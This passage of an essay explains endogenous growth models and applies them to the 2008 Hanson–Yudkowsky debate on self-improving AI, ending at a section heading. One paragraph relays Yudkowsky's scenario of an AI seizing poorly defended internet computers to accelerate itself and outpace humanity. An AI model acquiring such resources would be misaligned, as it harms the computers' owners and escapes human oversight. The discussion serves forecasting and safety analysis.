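# Endogenous growth theory as a model of self-improvement in economies and in AI

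## How growth theory describes an economy that improves itself

Endogenous growth theory is the branch of economics that explains technological progress from within the economy. Older theories assumed that technology improved by some percentage every year, without explaining why. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, described growth as an outcome of the economic system itself that doesn't require outside forces. In such a model, people pay for research, which produces ideas that raise output, and some of the extra output funds more machines, more people and more research.

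That description would also fit a computer program that writes better versions of itself, and people who try to forecast how AI will affect AI research have borrowed the economists' equations. These equations can be checked against more than a century of economic data. One difficulty is that the same equation can produce growth that fades, continues at a steady percentage, or explodes, depending on the size of a few exponents.

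### Output, capital, labour and technology

Output, written Y, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, at constant prices. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and tools that people produced earlier and now use to make other things. Labour, N, is the number of workers. A common way to connect them is the production function

Y = A K^α N^(1−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and gives the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 percent. One third is a typical value, and the examples below use it. The two exponents add up to one, so an economy that doubles both its capital and its workers doubles its output. (Build an identical factory across the street and staff it with identical workers.) If it doubles the capital and keeps the same workers, output rises by only 26 percent. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and a good deal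 hangs on it.

The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and the usual measure of the level of technology. Statisticians can't count TFP directly, as they can machines or workers, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour don't account for. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. With α at one third, capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP.

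Total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated as a remainder, so it absorbs errors in the measurement of everything else. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists several choices that change the estimate, including how much growth is attributed to schooling, how capital's share of income enters the calculation, and whether the model allows for resources stuck in the wrong firms. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) adds that TFP combines new technology with better institutions and anything else that makes labour and capital more efficient. These problems matter because much of the evidence on how fast economies improve themselves relies on TFP.

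### Why saving alone levels off

The plainest way for an economy to improve itself is to save part of what it makes and build machines with it. In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out where that leads. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into capital, so that dK/dt = sY, with output counted after replacing whatever wears out. The labour force grows at a constant rate n. Write c for capital per worker and f(c) for the output one worker produces with it. Then

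dc/dt = s f(c) − n c

The term s f(c) is the new capital that each worker's saving provides, and n c is the new capital per worker needed to equip newcomers as well as everyone else. Because of diminishing returns, each extra machine per worker adds less output and therefore less saving, while the capital needed for newcomers rises in proportion to c. At some level of capital per worker, the two terms are equal. Below that level, saving exceeds what newcomers need and capital per worker rises, while above it saving falls short and capital per worker falls. The economy therefore moves towards this level wherever it starts. Once there, capital, output and the labour force all grow at the rate n, so output per worker stays constant.

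A higher saving rate raises the level of output per worker at which growth stops. For the production function above, Solow's formula puts that level at (s/n)^(α/(1−α)) when A equals 1. With α at one third, a country that doubles its saving rate grows faster for a while, then stops growing once output per worker is 41 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Reed College's course text on growth notes that many people find this counterintuitive, since it means governments cannot raise long-run growth by encouraging investment. Output per worker can keep growing only if A keeps rising, and in Solow's model the causes of that rise lie outside the model.

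Solow did notice an exception. If an economy is productive enough and thrifty enough that s f(c) stays above n c however large c becomes, capital per worker grows beyond all limits. The simplest example is the "AK" model, which sets α equal to 1 and leaves out labour:

Y = AK

Here A is a fixed number, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. The growth rate is the saving rate times A, minus the rate at which capital wears out. With a saving rate of 20 percent, an A of 0.35 and capital wearing out at 5 percent a year, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Raising the saving rate to 25 percent permanently increases growth to 3.75 percent a year. In Solow's model, a higher saving rate raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

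Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, traces the idea to John von Neumann in the 1940s and describes its rediscovery in the 1980s, when Robert Lucas and others interpreted K more broadly, as human skill or knowledge. Constant returns are hard to believe for physical machines, since a tenth computer on a desk does little for the person using it. Steady growth also requires the exponent to be exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, as in Solow's model, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The Foundation for American Innovation article reasonably emphasizes this "knife edge", which also appears when ideas replace machines in the model.

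### Ideas, and who pays for them

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Paul Romer (1990) used "technology" to mean the instructions people follow for combining raw materials. The materials have not changed, but people have found new ways to combine them. A century before Romer's paper, the only visual use for iron oxide was as a pigment; by 1990, manufacturers were coating plastic tape with it to make video recordings.

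Instructions are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. Making a million workers more productive by giving them computers requires building a million computers, but the spreadsheet code only has to be written once. Skills are rival, like computers. Romer's example is the ability to add. A person cannot use it in two places at the same time, teaching it to a second pupil costs as much as teaching it to the first, and it is lost when that person dies, whereas a design can still be used after its designer's death.

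Romer then asked how much a firm's output grows when it doubles its inputs. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage (the paper has "trillion", evidently a slip for bytes). A second factory with another 100 workers doubles that to 4 million megabytes, and the firm doesn't have to design the drive again. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes a year, so doubling every input would have tripled output.

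So there are constant returns to factories and workers, and increasing returns to factories, workers and ideas together. This matters for growth because new workers need their own equipment but can share existing ideas. In Solow's equation, the term n c is the saving needed to equip new workers, and it eventually uses up all the saving. Ideas have no such term. Income per person depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, which is much easier to raise than an average per person.

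Increasing returns, however, are a problem for the theory of markets. If a firm pays for every worker and machine at the full value of what each adds, those payments use up the whole of output and leave nothing for the inventor. Under perfect competition, drives would sell for what it costs to make one more, and nobody could recover the cost of the 10,000 hours spent designing them. Romer's model therefore gives the inventor a patent, and hence some market power, so that the owner of a design can charge more than the cost of production and use the profit to cover the research. The patent stops others from selling the widget, but they can still read the patent and learn from it how to design what Romer called a "wodget". Because later inventors don't pay for that help, the market in the model invests too little in research.

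This is what makes the technology endogenous. Research becomes a job that people take for the wages, and its output follows the equation

dA/dt = δ L A

in which L is research effort (Romer measured it as the human capital of the people employed in research), A is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant for how productive research is. Two engineers with the same schooling, a hundred years apart, do not get the same amount done, because the later one can draw on everything that others worked out in between. Romer assumed that this help grows in full proportion to the stock. Divide both sides by A and the growth rate of technology comes out as δL: a constant research staff produces constant percentage growth, and twice the staff produces twice the growth.

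Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." If the production of new knowledge rose less than proportionally with A, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. Strict proportionality was convenient, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out, but he treated the question as an empirical one. In 2019, Jones observed that the equation is the AK model with knowledge in place of capital, and that it would sustain growth even if ideas were as rival as machines. On this view, nonrivalry is the deeper discovery, and the steady exponential growth of the 1990 model owes more to the exponent on A. Jones had already disputed that exponent in the 1990s because research effort kept rising while growth did not.

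### The ideas production function

The usual remedy is to leave the exponents open and let evidence settle them:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

This is the ideas production function, the equation for the speed at which new ideas arrive.

The exponent λ reflects the duplication penalty. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers may race each other to the same result or wait for the same equipment, which puts λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

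The exponent β measures how much harder each further proportional improvement gets as ideas accumulate. With a fixed research staff, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. At β = 0, improvements get no harder and the equation reduces to Romer's. With β between 0 and 1, a larger stock of ideas still helps researchers, who add more each year than the year before, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. At β = 1, a larger stock no longer helps, and the staff adds the same absolute amount every year to a growing total. Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks. If β were negative, improvements would get easier and a fixed staff would produce accelerating growth. Some papers write φ for 1 − β, so Romer's case is φ = 1, and φ = 0 corresponds to β = 1.

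Erdil and colleagues point out that the older exogenous theory is a special case of this model. When λ and β are both zero, technology improves at the rate δ regardless of how much research anyone does.

Much of the later argument concerns the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 1 and β is 2, then r is one half, and the world has to quadruple its cumulative research effort to double its technology. In Romer's case β is zero, so r has no finite value.

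### Three feedback loops

In this kind of economy, growth can lead to further growth in three ways, each of which depends on a link that may not hold.

Existing ideas help people find new ones only if β is below 1. For that help to sustain exponential growth without growth in the number of researchers, β must be zero or less, which is a much stronger condition. If β is between 0 and 1, researchers still benefit from earlier ideas, but growth slows when the number of researchers stays constant.

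Output also becomes capital, which produces more output. The link in this loop is the return on the extra capital, and with α at one third the loop dies out for the reason Solow gave. It still amplifies improvements in technology. Better technology raises output, part of the gain is invested in machines, and the machines raise output further, by a smaller amount each round. When TFP grows steadily, output per worker ends up growing 1/(1−α) times as fast as TFP, or one and a half times as fast if α is one third.

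The longest of the loops runs through population. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a loop in which more ideas raise output, more output leads to more people, and more people have more ideas. This requires that parents use extra income to raise more surviving children, that some of those children look for ideas, and that the ideas raise output enough to sustain the next round. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population growth over many thousands of years is consistent with this loop. In richer countries, higher income stopped leading to more births during the demographic transition, which Coefficient Giving dates to about 1880. A country can keep adding researchers after that by moving a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

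A loop that fades when left to itself can still matter in company. Suppose that research effort, for whatever reason, rises in proportion to technology, so that A can stand in for L. The ideas production function then becomes

dA/dt = δ A^(1+λ−β)

and whenever λ is larger than β, which is to say whenever r is above 1, the exponent on A is above 1. Ideas may be getting harder to find the whole time. What matters is whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to outrun the difficulty.

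### What the exponent does to doubling times

The arithmetic is simple enough to do in full. Fold everything into one equation, dA/dt = kA^p, with k a constant, and ask how long A takes to double, and then to double again. The answer is that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. If the first takes ten years:

| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
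| 0.5 | 10 years | 14.1 | 20 | 40 | about 750 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 10 years | 7.1 | 5 | 2.5 | about 33 years |

At p = 1 the doubling time is constant, so growth is exponential. At p = 0.5 each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. A keeps rising, roughly with the square of time, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

At p = 1.5 each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. The infinite series 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + ... adds up to about 3.4, so infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 times the length of the first one, here 34 years. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and hyperbolic if it would also reach infinity at a finite date, as in this case. No real quantity reaches infinity. Limits on energy, materials or the time it takes to run an experiment will slow growth first, so the date is best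 read as the latest moment by which the equation must have stopped being true.

When the exponent p is only slightly above 1, observers could watch the system for several doublings and mistake its growth for exponential. At p = 1.05, each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, and the system reaches infinity after about 29 times the length of the first doubling.

### The 2 percent record

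Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, however, that income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that pace it doubles every 35 years, and it has risen nearly twentyfold over the period. Slides that Jones prepared for a February 2026 talk on the same theme list electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones among the technologies that arrived during those years. None of them produced a visible, lasting change in the growth rate, but Jones suggests in the slides that they may have kept growth from slowing down.

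The one-exponent equation shows roughly how tight this constraint is. Suppose A is income per person, and it starts out growing at 2 percent a year. With p = 1.5, it would have reached infinity after a century, some fifty years ago. With p = 0.5, growth today would be down to 0.8 percent. Even p = 1.05 would by now have raised growth to about 2.35 percent, though that change might not be noticeable on the chart. These figures don't determine β, because income is a poor measure of the stock of ideas, and over those 150 years Americans also spent longer in school and put far more people into research. But whatever the combination of forces, income grew for more than four doublings very much as if the exponent were 1.

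Nothing in the three loops requires growth to be steady. Inventors build on earlier inventions, a good part of output goes back into capital, and the country has many more people and researchers than it had in the 1870s. Some of these forces should raise the growth rate and others should lower it, and there is no evident reason for them to cancel out. Steady growth would also require ideas to become harder to find at an even pace. Jones's own explanation relies on this, though he admits he finds it surprising. A diamond mine can have rich veins next to poor ones, and nobody has shown why the supply of ideas should be more regular.

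## The 2008 dispute over whether self-improving AI is a new kind of growth

The American growth record comes from an economy in which people do the research. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog over whether growth theory could also describe an AI that does research on itself. Hanson is at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published their posts and comments as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

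Yudkowsky expected a single AI to rewrite itself and leave everyone else far behind within weeks or hours, which he called "foom." Most critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that it would happen in one place. Hanson also expected much faster growth. He extrapolated from a few sudden jumps in past growth rates, and by Yudkowsky's account this led him to forecast a world economy that doubles every month. At that pace, the economy would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, while American income per person has taken about 35 years to double. The two disagreed about what would cause such a jump and who would share in it.

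### Hanson's case from ordinary feedback loops

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until it can undersell most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's project, proposed in 1962, to use computers to build better computer tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and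 users.

Hanson made the general version of this argument in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, a post named after dot-com companies' sales forecasts, which stayed flat and then shot up. He listed several feedback loops that economists already knew about. A larger population contains more inventors. Cheaper transport lets firms serve larger markets and specialise, and some of them specialise in transport. Tougher equipment opens up new places to farm and mine, and cheaper data storage lets businesses study more of what they do. Despite these loops, few nations have had long periods of accelerating growth.

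A feedback loop can amplify growth without accelerating it, as investment in machines does in Solow's model. Hanson pointed out in the comments that growth theory contains many such loops, so finding one in AI research does little to show that self-improving AI is a new kind of growth.

Hanson also imagined a founder who studies many models of demand, finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or explosive sales, and cites the explosive ones to ask for money. Investors would be right to refuse, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids such growth. Hanson agreed that some things grow explosively, but said that being able to write a model that predicts explosive growth is poor evidence that it will happen. His point is fair, but how low the odds are depends on which past ventures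 resemble a self-improving AI, and the two men never agreed on that.

Hanson wanted forecasts of unfamiliar things to rely on concepts that had already worked on familiar ones, and hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking growth theory. Yudkowsky asked how forecasters following this rule would have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence, if they could use only concepts testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that such forecasters might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. The concession mattered because Yudkowsky thought AI would be a change of the same order.

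### Hanson's growth model with machine workers

Hanson had already tried the approach he recommended in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a manuscript from 1998. It takes a model like Solow's and adds computers, first as equipment and then as workers. With the parameter values he chose, output is

Y = A N^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

where N is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education and training. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns on purpose, to rule out super-exponential growth.

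A machine can complement workers, making their work more valuable, or substitute for them by doing the work itself. Carriages raised the demand for horses, for example, and cars replaced them. In Hanson's model, computers start out too expensive to replace anyone, and wages rise along with output per person. Computer prices keep falling until it pays to build machines that can do human jobs, and N then includes machines as well as people. Investors shift their money between ordinary computers and machine workers until both earn the same return. From then on, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, possibly to less than a person needs to live on. Human incomes can still rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of the capital.

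The growth rate follows from a short formula. Write h for the exponent on work that only people can do, and m for the exponent on everything computers do. Then

growth of output = (g_A + h g_N + m g_P) / (0.5 − m)

where g_A is the growth of general technology, g_N the growth of the human population and g_P the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson set the first at 1 percent a year and the second at 1.5 percent, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Before machine workers, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02. Afterwards h is zero and m is 0.27.

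| Percent a year | People do the work | Machines can do it |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population growth, times h | 0.38 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers, times m | 0.69 | 9.36 |
| Sum | 2.07 | 10.36 |
| Divided by 0.5 − m | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3 | 45 |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

Most of the tenfold increase comes from the third row, where factories make labour and it gets cheaper as quickly as computers do. The smaller divisor roughly doubles the effect, because extra output now pays for extra workers, whereas before the number of workers depended on births. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that h falls only to 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

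Hanson also modeled machines taking over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The transition could still be quick. In one example, the share of job types done by machines rises from 25 to 75 percent in four years, while output per person grows by 22 percent a year.

In all these cases, technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, so Hanson regarded the results as conservative. He tried one endogenous version based on learning by doing, in which producers get better at making things as they make more of them. General technology rises with the economy's cumulative output to the power 0.23, and computer prices fall with the cumulative use of computers to the power 0.89. These values reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. If machines then take over enough work to lower h from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months.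 At 0.24, there is no steady growth path and the growth rate keeps rising.

A model made from standard parts therefore explodes once machines have taken over about 4 percent of labour's role in production. The divisor in this version is 0.27 minus about nine times m. It starts at only 0.09, so moving 0.01 from people to computers is enough to reduce it to zero. A result that depends so heavily on the second decimal place is weak evidence that growth will explode. Still, Hanson's preferred tools did not rule out the acceleration Yudkowsky expected. Hanson put this version aside to keep his estimates conservative.

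### Yudkowsky's case from the unchanging brain

Yudkowsky thought that every loop on Hanson's list had the same fixed part, the human brain. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post from June 2008, he compared technology with evolution. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't change how natural selection works. A few adaptations, such as sexual reproduction, did change it, and biologists divide the history of life by them. Similarly, each scientific discovery helps with the next, but the brain making the discoveries has the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Yudkowsky likened the brain to a protected interpreter, which is software that runs other programs but can't be altered by them.

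A self-improving AI would have no such protected part. Yudkowsky's example is an AI asked to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, except that the AI itself uses the old method, so it can install the new one and start its next job with a better memory. Writing and science changed what people knew and how they checked it, but nobody has rewired a brain to make it better at research.

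The ideas production function can express this argument. So far, better technology has raised research effort L mainly by making it possible to feed and pay more researchers, whose brains have stayed much the same. If the researcher is itself a product of the technology, every improvement raises L directly. When L rises in proportion to A, the exponent on A goes from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. On this reading, Yudkowsky's loop is the existing growth loop with a direct link added from technology to research effort, which removes the delay while new researchers grow up.

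Hanson's reply was similar. He wrote that almost anything can be described either as new or as another case of something familiar, and that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up further ways to grow. Yudkowsky called it weak to choose a description too coarse to include the new loop and then extend the old trend. But a growth equation can include the loop, as the last paragraph shows. Yudkowsky's other point, that better minds differ from additional minds, is harder to model. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do a human's work. A model that measures research effort in numbers of workers has to convert a smarter researcher into some number of ordinary ones at a rate nobody knows.

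### Bonds, Intel's computers and dy/dt = e^y

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained which loops he meant with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. Cumulative earnings after t years become 100,500t instead of 100,000t, a slightly steeper straight line. If the friend instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, the holding grows exponentially at 4 percent a year.

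Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to imagine giving a friend an unexpected $10,000. The windfall will raise the friend's long-run earnings if they invest half of any money they receive, but not if they buy a single $100 bond every year whatever happens. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can be run on its own code, but it gets faster only once, so Yudkowsky counted that as buying one bond.

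He then applied the test to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, and took the doubling time to be 18 months. A reader had objected that chip engineers already use computers, so the loop already exists. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed machines from 2018 whose workings they couldn't inspect. He guessed that the doubling time would change to something like 17 or 19 months, and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

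A commenter who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, and had run its AI lab, wrote under *Sustained Strong Recursion* that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. Engineers simulate a chip to find the slowest paths through it, and a more accurate simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Clusters of old machines would be a poor substitute for faster computers, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change. The commenter estimated that engineers with computers from ten years in the future could get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. However, the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and the commenter cautiously assumed no speed-up there. Yudkowsky thanked the engineer and said he hadn't known that Intel relied so heavily on physical simulation.

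The correction complicates Yudkowsky's larger argument. If computers had long been speeding up chip design, much of the feedback loop was already closed, yet Moore's Law had remained roughly exponential. The engineer explained that design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which absorbed the extra computing power.

Yudkowsky's mathematical example closes the loop completely. Imagine that the researchers are uploads, human minds running as software, and that they run on the chips they design. The rest of the economy runs on the same chips, with robots that speed up to match. In the ordinary world, computer speed s grows with calendar time t, and with suitable units

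s = e^t

Yudkowsky supposed that progress really depends on how much time the researchers experience. For human researchers this makes no difference, because they experience one year per year. Uploads on faster chips experience more. Write y for the time they have experienced. Computer speed is then e^y, and because y accumulates at the speed of the computers,

dy/dt = s = e^y

Moving the terms in y to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity.

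The first doubling of computer speed takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine months on the calendar, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The whole series adds up to 36 months. This version assumes that the researchers move to new chips only after each full doubling. If they upgrade continuously, as the equation implies, the doublings take about 13, 6.5 and 3.2 months, and the whole series adds up to about 26 months. Computer speed then follows ds/dt = s^2, the one-exponent growth equation with p = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

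Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if chip technology got stuck for ten years, from 2020 to 2030. If the researchers had started at human speed in 2008, they would be 256 times faster by 2020, and would live through all ten years in two weeks of calendar time.

He called the scenario unrealistic, partly because physics limits computation and partly because it makes minds faster but not smarter, and he considered greater intelligence the more important change. The scenario also attributes s = e^t to researchers working at a constant speed, which assumes that their number was constant too, or didn't matter. In the ideas production function, this is Romer's case, with β equal to zero. If chipmakers needed ever larger teams and budgets to keep up the pace, then β is above zero and the same substitution gives slower growth. With λ at 1, a β of 0.5 lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, and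 a β of 1 lowers it to 1, which is ordinary exponential growth even with the uploads.

### Arguments over recursion, labour and the meaning of a trend

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was using "recursive" to mean both accelerating growth and a loop in which each factor helps the next. In his view, nobody yet knew whether self-improving AI would be recursive in the first sense, or whether a loop of the second kind would accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a change made to a system, which replaces y = F(t), where progress depends on time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made.

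Hanson then asked how Engelbart could have been "not recursive enough", as Yudkowsky had put it, if the definition didn't allow for degrees. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to an investment with a low rate of interest, and returned to the test of intervening and seeing whether the effect was tremendous or only fractional. Hanson didn't see where to draw that line outside a very simple model. The one-exponent equation has a natural dividing line at p = 1, but p would be hard to measure in a real laboratory.

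They had a similar argument about labour. Yudkowsky read the 1998 paper and complained that it considered only cheaper workers, not workers who think faster. Hanson replied that simple economic models use a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many programmers don't accomplish as much as the original number would in a hundred times as many years. Someone with computers that are a hundred times faster can use them to run more researchers or faster ones, so the gain must be at least as large as from speed alone.

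Under the duplication penalty, with λ at 0.5, having a hundred times as many researchers makes progress only ten times as fast. If the same researchers instead do everything a hundred times faster, including experiments, progress is a hundred times as fast. Hanson accepted that it could be reasonable to model researchers' speed differently from their number, but he did not do so in his own model.

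Yudkowsky's broader complaint, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, was that past data fit too many theories. Moore's Law might be a regular function of calendar time. It might result from investment that grows even faster than computing power, which would be a sign of diminishing returns. Or it might depend on how much thinking researchers do at the speed of a human brain. All three theories fit the same historical curve, but they predict very different outcomes once the researchers run on chips. He made the same point about endogenous growth theory, using Martin Weitzman's model in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. If the model only requires that there be more ideas than people can explore, then data that fit the model support only that assumption.

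Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own theories had been checked even less. Both had a point. Decades of work had made growth theory a good description of economies with human researchers, but every economy in the data had them, so the data could not show what happens without them. But Yudkowsky's three readings of Moore's Law are easier to tell apart than he suggested. Chipmakers' spending and staff numbers are on record, so researchers can check whether constant progress required growing effort.

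### Flatline or blow up

*Recursive Self-Improvement* contains the strongest claim in the exchange. Yudkowsky wrote there that a process feeding back into itself "should either flatline or blow up", and that anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". His two examples of flatlining were the self-optimising compiler and EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb and made a few useful changes to them before it stalled. He illustrated the threshold between the two outcomes with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons and grows if it leads to 1.0006.

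Yudkowsky's own substitution can test this. Start with progress that follows a power of time, y = t^p, then replace t with y and treat the result as the rate of progress, which gives dy/dt = y^p. This is the one-exponent growth equation again, and Yudkowsky is right that steady exponential growth needs exactly p = 1. Below 1, however, y still rises without limit, though its percentage growth rate falls. Yudkowsky told Hanson that when returns are less than proportional, the recursive version ends up slower than the original. For power curves it ends up faster. The square root of t, for example, becomes t^2/4, which is larger at every t above about 2.5.

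If the question is whether people could keep up, p can also be some distance from the knife edge without the outcome being extreme. Suppose an AI's first doubling in ability takes a year. Becoming about a thousand times better, which is ten doublings, then takes 75 years at p = 0.5, about 20 at 0.8, exactly 10 at 1, nearly six at 1.2 and a little over three at 1.5. Some of these speeds would be alarming, but none amounts to a standstill or a change within weeks.

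If the first doubling takes a week, however, even p = 0.8 gives a thousandfold improvement in 20 weeks. Yudkowsky's looser version of the claim, which Hanson quoted back at him, was that AI would be either much too slow to matter on a human timescale or much too fast to follow. That depends on the starting speed at least as much as on recursion. His better argument for it was that processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so a working AI design might start out thinking far faster than people do.

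The exponent could also change over time. An AI's progress might speed up while easy improvements remain and slow down once they run out. Economists also have a model in which growth settles at a steady rate for any β above zero, but it relies on a steadily growing supply of researchers from outside the feedback loop. With self-improving AI, that supply would become part of the loop.

So the outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder. Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence that they might not get harder. He observed that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *erectus* had taken from *Homo habilis*. Natural selection had apparently kept improving brains without slowing down. Hanson answered that a factor of four came nowhere near showing this, and that a proper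 demonstration would be worth publishing. His objection holds because the evidence is a few steps in one lineage, nobody knows how strong the selection was at each step, and anyone who asks the question belongs to a lineage in which selection did produce better brains.

They also disagreed about why returns diminish. Yudkowsky blamed much of it on poor incentives, regulation, taxes and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which would affect a single mind. Hanson gave a simpler explanation, that people make the easiest improvements first. An AI improving itself would presumably do the same, so Hanson has the stronger argument here, although it doesn't establish how fast the easy improvements run out.

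### One AI or a whole economy

A growth equation with a single A for the whole world doesn't show who will own the improvements, and Hanson disputed this part of Yudkowsky's forecast most. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay where they were made. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he pointed out that AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs, and that nobody building a new program bought ready-made learned content from another. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. Its gains would therefore compound within its own system, and humans would be like a country that can't adopt any of the new technology.

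He also described a way for an AI to pull ahead with little recursion. An AI improving slowly might rent a lot of computing power or take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, every later improvement would run on the larger system, which might be enough to push it past the threshold.

Hanson thought information would leak from a leader to its rivals, and that conditions such as shared standards, trade in parts and the chance to copy what works would keep the leader from getting far ahead. Farming and industry had spread more evenly than the advantage of humans over other apes, mainly, he thought, because information about them leaked more easily. He expected a jump in growth from AI to be worldwide unless the barriers around AI were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

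In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people there had organised themselves, and no one fully understood how that organisation worked. Nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities and use it to conquer the world, because a good city depends on getting many details right. Hanson expected the same of minds. His argument and Yudkowsky's rest on different guesses about whether intelligence has a few deep principles or a great many small ones, and growth data provide little evidence about which guess is right.

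### How each restated the case

In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a self-improving AI, given all the possible bottlenecks and windfalls. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) put the question in more economic terms. It starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by investing computing power, faster computers or better algorithms in its own improvement. He noted that others had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic growth, but hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally. *New report*, the post announcing the work, presented these returns as a set of open questions. The ratio r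 = λ/β is one way to measure them.

Hanson developed his side in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Engineers scan human brains and run them as software, without needing to understand how intelligence works. Firms can copy a trained worker as often as they can afford the hardware, so labour grows as fast as factories can build computers, as in the 1998 model. Hanson suggested that such an economy might double every month or so. Its growth comes from huge numbers of ems working and trading in dense cities. Biological humans can no longer compete for jobs and live on what they own.

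## Steady growth from harder ideas and more researchers

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected the supply of research to depend on computers one day. In the twentieth century it depended on people, and rich countries kept increasing the number of researchers. If Romer's equation is right, growth should have risen in proportion to that number.

### More researchers, flat growth

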